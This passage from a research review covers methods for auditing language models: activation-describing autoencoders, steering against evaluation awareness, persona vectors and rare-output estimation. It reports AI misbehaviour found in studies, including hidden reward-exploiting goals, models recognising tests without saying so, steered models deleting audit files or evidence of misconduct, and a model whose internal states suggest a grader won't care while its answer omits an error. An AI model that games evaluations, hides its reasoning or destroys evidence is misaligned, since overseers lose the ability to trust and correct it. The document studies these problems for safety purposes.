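Natural language autoencoders can also find secret words in models they were not trained on. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions across twelve Taboo models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the word for most of their models by describing the difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*).

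Karvonen and colleagues also used such differences to examine six models they had fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. An auditing agent, also a language model, read the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuning had changed. It averaged 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier white-box method and slightly better than with black-box methods. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model, which may have been impossible because most of the models behaved normally on other topics. Knowing the topic would help a tester choose prompts but not predict the model's answers.

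### Auditing a model with a hidden goal

In Anthropic's automated auditing benchmark, the model being audited has a hidden goal of exploiting the biases of reward models. It is the same model used in the work on attribution graphs. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions the model, uses any other tools it has, and writes a report. The agent succeeds if the report establishes that the model knows its odd habits match documented reward-model biases.

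Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with an autoencoder could win without any access to the training data. The autoencoder also raised the win rate of agents that could search all the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on similar general text did not reliably help in either case. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which included invented documents about the biases, searching worked well by itself and the autoencoder added nothing.

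The number of odd habits the agents found matters more for prediction than the win rate, and the autoencoder did not significantly increase that number. It mainly helped the agents explain habits they had already seen. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which an earlier grader had undervalued. This change may be reasonable, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

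The verbaliser also began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so its weights already contained the facts about reward models. An auditor who only wants to discover those facts may not mind whether they came from the activation or the verbaliser's weights. But the source matters if the auditor wants to claim that the model was using those facts when it wrote a particular reply.

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They described activations at 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. *Natural Language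 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, which is a weaker claim than saying the descriptions report a belief. The rates are uncalibrated, so they are useful only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

### The prompt, the describer or the tested model

A correct description can come from the tested model's processing, the prompt, or the describer's own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

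Li and colleagues began with a test from *LatentQA*, in which the describer receives activations on a phrase that names a subject, such as LeBron James, and answers questions about the subject, such as which sport he plays. Pan and colleagues had reported an average accuracy of about 70%, compared with 38% for linear probes. Li and colleagues added a baseline that received the phrase and the question as plain text, with no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the describer and the baseline both averaged 64%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline scored 68% and the describer 61%.

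Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and had Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. Llama's accuracy again averaged about 64%. A model that describes activations could therefore pass the test by recovering the prompt and answering from general knowledge, a problem known as text inversion.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on biographies of made-up people, whose facts the describer could not know. When the facts fitted the names, the describer got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, so the describer had probably been guessing from the names. With invented countries, foods and sports, it scored zero on every question. They also reversed the experiment by teaching the invented facts to the describer instead of the tested model. The describer still gave those facts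 in 12% to 45% of cases.

Karvonen and colleagues responded to an earlier version of this work by building their own set of shuffled biographies. On open models, their oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly, and untrained describers answered about 5%. They argue that the facts may be hard to find in the activations at all, since linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset. But the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly, so a black-box test would have been far more effective. The Taboo results are a better reply to the critique, because neither the prompt nor the describer's training links the model to its secret word.

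In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen3-8B couldn't report from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen3-8B was from either source, so a tester with access to a stronger model might not need the activations for these questions. Mossing also worked on the original autoencoders, so the experiment is partly a reply from their developers.

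### Fluent descriptions with invented details

Descriptions often include confabulations, plausible details that are false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims made by four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. One text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three other names. Some unsupported claims may still accurately describe the activation, such as what the model predicts will come next.

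The same descriptions contained enough information for a judge model given nothing else to pick the true next 32 tokens from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. But that test has no baseline that reads the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full text would probably do well on their own similar tests. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related result in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

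Descriptions are less useful for predicting an answer that the model has to work out. Researchers gave open models competition mathematics problems to answer immediately, with no written working. A second model then described the activation just before the answer. The table covers the 123 easiest problems. Each model solved 45 of them.

| Model's answer in the description | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
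|---|---|---|
| Correct answers mentioned | 84% | 78% |
| Correct answers singled out | 42% | 44% |
| Wrong answers mentioned | 47% | 38% |
| Wrong answers singled out | 0% | 10% |

A description often listed several numbers, so a tester could rarely tell which one the model would give, especially when the model was about to make a mistake. The activations came from about two-thirds of the way through the network, where the model may not yet have computed its final answer.

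A description may contain a convincing solution that the model didn't work out itself. When an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B received activations from the problem text, it could give clear working that led to the right answer, and it seemed to do so just as often when Qwen3-8B had got the problem badly wrong. The oracle had probably recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The reconstructor recovered the activation as well from the best of ten invented descriptions as from the real one. A low reconstruction error therefore can't prove that the reasoning in a description took place in the model.

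More training doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose in three open models. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the rate with a short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague.

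### Turning a description into a forecast

A description is most useful as a hypothesis. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the model answered in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", but the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples in the data.

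A tester choosing which hypotheses to pursue can start with broad themes, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific details. They also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Reading every token is rarely practical, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. If the describer answers questions, the tester should also try rewording them, since simple changes of wording moved the scores of Anthropic's oracles by about 10 points. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answers don't show how certain the oracle is.

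As a text-only baseline, the tester should give the same question and prompt to a describer that receives no activations. As a second control, the tester can supply activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. Lek and colleagues give the example of "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A describer that names the same lender for both has identified the topic but not who did what.

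Finally, the tester should write down what the description implies the model will do on new prompts, run the model on them, and compare these predictions with those of a predictor that reads only the text. For example, if a description implies that the model is following a hint, removing the hint should change its answer. Results from such tests are discouraging so far. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several methods that use activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than a transcript-only baseline at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

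## Changing activations to simulate untested conditions

Some conditions, such as ordinary use, are hard to recreate in a test. A tester can write a scenario in which an AI agent finds evidence of its own misconduct and has a chance to delete it. But if the agent recognises the scenario as a test, its refusal to delete the evidence is a weak indication of what it would do in a real company. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

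A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it recognizes that it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when testers asked it afterwards, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of being evaluated without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

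Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activations during a run. It may help testers find out how a model would behave if it didn't recognize a scenario as a test. If a direction represents the idea that the scenario is a test, the tester can weaken it, run the same scenario and see whether the model still refuses. The tester has to assume that the steered model behaves as it would if it took the scenario to be real.

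### Finding a direction and changing it

The tester starts with prompts that differ mainly in the condition of interest. In one pair from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, the first prompt describes an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and the second describes an AI having a conversation with a user. The direction v is the difference between the average activations h at a chosen layer:

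v = mean(h on test prompts) − mean(h on ordinary prompts)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The tester can then shift every activation by a fixed amount α, which is negative when the aim is to weaken the concept:

h′ = h + αu

Alternatively, the tester can project the direction out, which removes however much of it each activation contains:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

Suppose u is (0.8, 0.6) and h is (4, 2), so the activation's value along u is 4.4. Shifting it with α = −2 gives (2.4, 0.8), whose value along u is 2.4. Projecting out u instead gives (0.48, −0.64), whose value along u is zero.

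Neither value has to match ordinary use. If activations from real conversations average 1.5 along u, projecting out u lowers that component to 0, and a large negative α can lower it much further. A tester who has activations from real conversations could instead set the component to their average by adding (1.5 − h · u)u.

To choose a layer, the tester can check where the direction best separates tests from other text. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) scores each new prompt by averaging the dot products of the direction with the activations at every token, then calculates the AUROC at each layer on a dataset of a different kind. It plots the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, which treats 0.2 and 0.8 as equally strong. For steering, the tester also needs to know whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5. A direction with an AUROC of 0.2 scores tests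 lower than ordinary prompts, so subtracting it could strengthen the awareness that the tester wants to weaken.

The tester also has to choose a strength, because a push that is too weak does nothing and one that is too strong garbles the output. The tester should choose it on separate prompts, as with a probe's layer. The test then needs two controls. Pushing the activations equally far in random directions shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the model at all, and a test of general ability shows whether the steered model can still reason. If the model deletes a file because it can no longer follow the instructions, the tester learns nothing about how it would behave in deployment.

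Steering can change how often a model mentions being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered three open reasoning models on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. One of them, QwQ, showed awareness of being tested in 22.9% of its responses without steering, in 54.7% when steered towards awareness, and in none when steered away from it. Steering the other two models away from awareness also reduced their rates to zero. But a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them, so the effect of steering on its other behaviour matters more.

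### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 invented scenarios that offered it a chance to act unethically in its own interest. Without steering, the model called the situation a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action, such as deleting audit files.

The researchers then subtracted 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting prompts. Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. Some subtractions also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios, though most rates were zero or between 1% and 5%. Ten random features reduced the mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions.

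The smaller increases could be due to chance. A model with a true rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of showing no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios, so a result of two against zero is weak evidence of an effect. With a true rate of 8%, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. However, the researchers tuned the strength to get the largest effects without badly degrading the output, and the highest of 14 results tends to overstate the typical one. The random features matched the other autoencoder features in size, but the four directions from contrasting prompts varied in size and had no matching control.

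In the card's most striking example, which came from one of those four, the model works for a company and has been sharing its techniques with students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the evidence unseen. The unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers subtracted the "testing" direction, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that this lack of discussion is unusual when models misbehave without steering. The steering might have pushed the model into taking every action open to it, or damaged its reasoning.

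Results also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. Steering produced misaligned actions in one or a few of them. In a test about financial crime, where the model mentioned tests only 10% of the time, steering produced no misaligned actions. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features, but the steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

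Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic therefore concludes that evaluation awareness only partly explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. An earlier training version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, which sometimes raised its rate of misaligned actions above Claude Sonnet 4's.

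The researchers also tested, without steering, whether the natural strength of four of the features could predict which responses would be misaligned. They collected ten responses to each of the 100 prompts from the earlier version. Among responses that did not mention a test, feature strength predicted misalignment only weakly, and even more weakly when the researchers used activations from the prompt alone. This check is more direct evidence about normal behaviour than the steering is, and it suggests that these features account for only a small part of the variation in misalignment.

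### Smaller effects in later models

Anthropic used a more uniform procedure for Claude Opus 4.5, subtracting every direction from the middle layer at 0.25 times that layer's average activation length. This was roughly the largest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. Misaligned behaviour rose modestly in the automated audits, but random features had a similar, weaker effect, so some of the rise came from disturbing the activations. Two tests on sabotage and crime showed no change. In a blackmail test, misaligned actions rose slightly under some of the directions but not under the random ones.

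On tests of deception and flattery, some directions made the model behave worse, others made it behave better, and random ones sometimes had effects just as large. A tester who tried only one direction might have confidently reported either result. The researchers also included two sets of biology questions to see whether the model was hiding its knowledge during tests. Scores on these did not change significantly, which gave no sign of hiding and is some evidence that the steered model kept its abilities.

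Steering Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, modestly increased its cooperation with harmful system prompts and other misuse, according to the system card as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests, or it might recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, which it would also do with real users. If the second explanation is correct, steering removes a safeguard that the deployed model would still have, so the steered model does not accurately simulate the deployed one. Mowshowitz remarks that it should not be hard to find out which explanation is correct. A tester could, for example, measure whether the same directions are active when real users make harmful requests.

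More recent system cards report the same awareness with less steering. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published that July, describes no steering experiments and relies on natural language autoencoders. Their descriptions of the model's activations often referred to a grader. In an expense audit whose prompt did not mention grading, the model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would point out a double-counted receipt, while the descriptions at the same tokens suggested that "the grader likely won't care". The model's final answer did not mention the double-counting.

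Such a description can't show what the model would have done if it had not been thinking about a grader. In the same card, the UK AI Security Institute warns that its good results for Claude Opus 5 may not represent the model's behavior in deployment, because it is unclear how much models act on an awareness of being evaluated that they never mention.

### Would the model ever be in that state?

Steering is a useful simulation only if the steered activations resemble those that occur naturally when a model isn't representing the concept of a test, and there are good reasons to doubt that they do.

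A shift in activations may be too large to simulate a real condition. Suppose an activation has 5,000 entries and a length of 100, so that Anthropic's setting of 0.25 would shift it by 25. If activations pointed equally often in every direction, the typical value along any one direction would be about 100/√5,000, or 1.4, and the shift would be nearly 18 times as large. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so the actual ratio may be much smaller. The tester can check by comparing the shift with the difference between tests and real conversations along the same direction. If the shift is many times larger than that difference, the model is probably in a state that no prompt would produce.

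A direction may also represent more than its label suggests. If it combined the idea of a test with the idea of behaving ethically, subtracting it would make the model both less suspicious and less ethical. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the contrasting prompts did not refer to good or bad behaviour, but it can't rule it out. Comparisons with random directions wouldn't reveal the problem, because random directions would contain neither idea.

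Anthropic points out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so a real effect doesn't have to mean that the model is behaving well for show. Whatever the reason, the size of the effect in deployment will remain unknown until someone tries the same method on a model whose deployed behaviour is already known.

### Models with a known answer

Hua, Qin and colleagues built such a model for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes how they trained it to add type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. It also learned to treat any dealings with a certain fictional company as an evaluation. Steering the model towards deployment reduced the type hints, which was the correct direction.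 This is the right kind of check, but the model was reacting to a cue its trainers had planted.

In the later study, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues wanted a model that would respond to more ordinary cues. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it detected an evaluation, without mentioning the sign or the evaluation in its reasoning. The sign serves as a label for each prompt. They steered this model with a direction built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts, and chose the steering strength on separate data to preserve performance. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the sign.

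| Dataset | No steering | Steered towards deployment | Steered towards evaluation | Prompt states that this is not an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 99.9 | 79.1 | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 63.2 | 37.9 | 62.6 | 0.9 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 0.9 | 37.5 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 0.2 | 40.8 | 0.0 |

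Steering towards deployment almost eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but left it in nine out of ten answers to MMLU exam questions. The simulation was least accurate on these questions, which the model most consistently treated as a test. A tester who used the steered MMLU run to predict behaviour in deployment would have wrongly concluded that the model prints the sign in ordinary use too.

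A plain statement in the system prompt worked far better, and it needs no access to the activations. It may not work as well on other models, because this one had learned from thousands of documents that the sign depends on whether it believes it is being evaluated. The wording also mattered. Telling the model that it was in deployment lowered the MMLU rate only to 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

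### Steering with a direction and reading it

Experiments on the same model show that a direction can change a behaviour without predicting it. On WildChat, pushing along Hua and colleagues' direction raised or lowered the rate of the sign as intended. But when Donnelly and colleagues measured the direction's natural strength just before the model began to reason, that strength predicted the sign no better than guessing (AUROC 0.477).

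On BBH, the same direction predicted the sign well, but the prompt's first word, which was always "Answer" or "Make", predicted it better, with an AUROC of 0.973. Across four datasets, this direction and three others from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. The best linear probe, which the researchers trained on the original model's reasoning with mentions of tests as labels, had a median of 0.661. The best of 22 ways to read the J-lens had a median of 0.717, and the best activation oracle readout had 0.632. An untrained copy of the model, used in place of the oracle, reached 0.580 with its best readout. All these figures probably overstate the methods' performance slightly, because the researchers chose the best versions after seeing the scores.

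Two things could explain the gap between steering and prediction. Strong steering can introduce an idea that the model then acts on, even if the model normally represents that idea along other directions. The researchers also took their directions from the original model, and later training may have changed how the new model represents evaluations. In either case, subtracting the direction could leave much of the model's actual awareness of being evaluated in place, which would fit the MMLU results.

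Successfully steering a model along a direction therefore doesn't show that the model was relying on that direction beforehand. This makes Anthropic's check of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without steering valuable, even though the predictive relationship it found was weak.

### Persona vectors and the effects of training

A tester may also want to predict how future training will change a model's behavior. Suppose a company plans to fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and worries that the model will start to flatter users. The company can't test for this by running the current model, which hasn't been fine-tuned yet.

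Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are activation directions for character traits such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that the method starts with only a plain-language description of the trait. The method then produces activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference between their averages. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, even if the model learned it during fine-tuning.

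To make a forecast, the tester projects the training data onto the vector before any fine-tuning takes place. A customer who asks for praise will get a flattering answer from almost any model, so the tester should compare each response in the data with the model's own response to the same prompt:

predicted shift = mean[(h(training response) − h(model's own response)) · u]

If the training responses average 6 along the flattery vector and the model's own responses average 2, the predicted shift is 4. This suggests that fine-tuning will make the model more flattering. The same calculation on individual training examples can show which ones contribute most, so that the company can remove them first.

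A shift of 4 is in units of activation. To translate it into a change in behaviour, the tester needs earlier fine-tuning runs with measured changes in flattery, some to fit the relationship and others to test it. The held-out runs should include ordinary datasets, because almost any method would rank datasets of deliberately flattering responses above the rest. A good baseline is a second language model that rates the training responses for flattery. The vector is worth using only if it predicts something that the baseline does not.

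The forecast also depends on the vector keeping its meaning as training changes the weights. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some support for this. It extracted vectors for four traits at different points in the initial training of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and used them to steer the finished assistant. Even vectors from early in training changed the assistant's behaviour as intended, although the vectors continued to change before stabilising. The experiment tested steering rather than prediction, however, and the section-sign model shows that a direction can steer well and still predict badly.

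## Estimating how often a rare output will occur

A tester who runs a model 10,000 times without a failure can still know little about how it will behave at scale. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives a 95% upper bound:

r ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the tester would need about 30 million runs without a failure.

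Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that need fewer runs. They wanted to estimate

P = Pr(M(x) = t), with the prompt x drawn from a distribution D

where M(x) is the next token the model picks under greedy decoding and t is a target token. All the randomness therefore comes from the prompt. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words.

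For each model and kind of prompt, the true probabilities came from running 2³² prompts (about 4.3 billion). The targets were up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could make only about 65,000 model calls per estimate, too few for plain sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

### Searching for inputs that produce the output

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution q, in which the target output is more common, and then corrects for the change. A prompt that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution:

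P ≈ (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · 1[M(xᵢ) = t]

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model outputs the target whenever the prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. If the tester puts that word in half of the prompts, each prompt that produces the target counts as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. About 500 of 1,000 prompts will produce it, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.000002/1,000, which equals the true rate of one in a million.

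The hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton's first method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token v at position i would raise the target's logit. It then makes the helpful tokens more likely:

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T)

Here sᵢ(v) is the token's average estimated effect, and a smaller T moves q further from the original distribution. The method samples each token independently, so it works badly if the target appears only for certain combinations of tokens, such as when the last two match.

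Their second method scores the whole prompt by the target's logit z(x):

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(z(x)/T)

This distribution is too complicated to sample from directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible prompts, changing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes prompts appear, in the long run, as often as they would if sampled directly.

Both methods return zero if they never find a prompt that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, but hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any particular one is easy to estimate at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

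### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

In activation extrapolation, the tester runs the model on ordinary prompts, fits a probability distribution to the activations or logits, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. The method doesn't need a prompt that produces the target.

The simplest version records the target's logit minus the highest logit and assumes this gap follows a bell curve. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target has the highest logit only when the gap reaches 0, which is five standard deviations above average. The chance of that is about 1 in 3.5 million. Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted form of this calculation as a baseline.

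Their main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), takes the final activation from each of n prompts and splits it into two parts. Part a lies along a direction chosen for its importance to the target, and part b is everything else. The method then combines every a with every b:

P ≈ (number of pairs for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes the target win) / n²

With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. The gain is largest when both parts contribute equally to the target, and there is no gain if only one part matters. In the best case, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million takes roughly 10,000 prompts to detect instead of 100 million.

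QLD first rescales the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but combining them freely is valid only if they are independent, a stronger condition. If the two parts are never extreme on the same prompt, QLD will still combine extreme values of both and may count successes the model could never produce.

### Which methods were more accurate

A value of 5 in the table means that the estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of five. The values are converted from Wu and Hilton's average squared errors in log probability. The constant is the best guess if the same one must be used for every target, and plain sampling could do little better.

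| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The random walk did better on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Running QLD on many more prompts improved it, but its performance levelled off below that of importance sampling, so its main problem was the assumption of independence.

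Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, and chose a, b and c using the true probabilities of other targets. This corrected systematic errors and turned estimates of zero into small positive numbers. A tester estimating a rare failure rate wouldn't have those true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest ones. They also introduced a method that breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. If s is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, and L₁, L₂ and so on are rising thresholds below zero, then

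Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) · Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · Pr(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ)

At each step, the algorithm discards the activations below a threshold and copies the others. It then moves the copies at random, while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. If one activation in ten passes the threshold at each of eight steps, the estimated probability is 1 in 100 million. The fitted distribution can be wrong for extreme activations, and the algorithm can reach activations that no text would produce.

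When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, QLD did better than the new method because QLD tends to overestimate. A tester who would much rather have a false alarm than miss a danger might therefore choose QLD, even though it is more biased. The true probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest targets, because an event with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 2³² prompts.

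Both studies cover only single tokens from very small models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 study of whole responses, in which Angell and colleagues estimated how often repeated sampling from a fixed prompt gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues steered the model to be less safe, sampled replies from the steered model, and reweighted them to match the original model. This took far fewer samples than running the original model.

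### Estimating without running the model

Wu and Hilton did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since tried to estimate a network's average output from its structure alone. *Competing with sampling*, ARC's post on its 2025 work, gives the example of a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but estimating the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million.

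The assumption that the three conditions are independent has to be justified by an understanding of the network. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate its average output at least as well as sampling can. If sampling uses 1/ε² runs, the algorithm may take about as much computing time, and its squared error, averaged over a range of questions about the network, should be at most

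ε² · (variance of the network's output)

The explanation could be as large as the network, and people might not be able to understand it. The basic conjecture is only that an explanation exists. A stronger version is that finding it takes about as much computation as training the network did.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC, May 2026) describes a method for multilayer perceptrons with random, untrained weights and inputs that follow a standard bell curve. In the first layer, each neuron's input z also follows a bell curve. If z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of max(z, 0) can be calculated without sampling and is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

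Later layers are harder to analyze because their inputs depend on each other and no longer follow bell curves exactly. The method tracks the means and covariances from layer to layer, along with higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. Including more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

The method did better than sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, over computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude and in some cases by a factor of over 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. Their proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used max(z, 0), which is not a polynomial.

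The method was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. N plain samples would usually include no such events.

These results don't yet apply to trained language models. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the "base case" and the step to trained networks will be much harder. In its 2025 post, ARC also mentions progress on trained two-layer networks.

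### Proving a limit on the error rate

A proof can guarantee that a model's error rate stays below some limit on a specified distribution of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a model makes such a proof shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

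This task has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length in arithmetic operations, and this proof takes about 2⁴⁷.

In the trained models, the head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to a number that is one smaller, and it copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

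Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues showed that a model handles a complicated input correctly if it handles certain simpler ones correctly. For example, the result for (5, 20, 50, 9) follows from results for inputs such as (5, 5, 50, 9) and (20, 20, 50, 9). They then had to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. They could also group different orderings together and assume the worst one, because order has little effect.

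This shortened the proof by a factor of about 4 million, but weakened the guarantee. Further shortcuts weakened it more:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Further shortcuts, with a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
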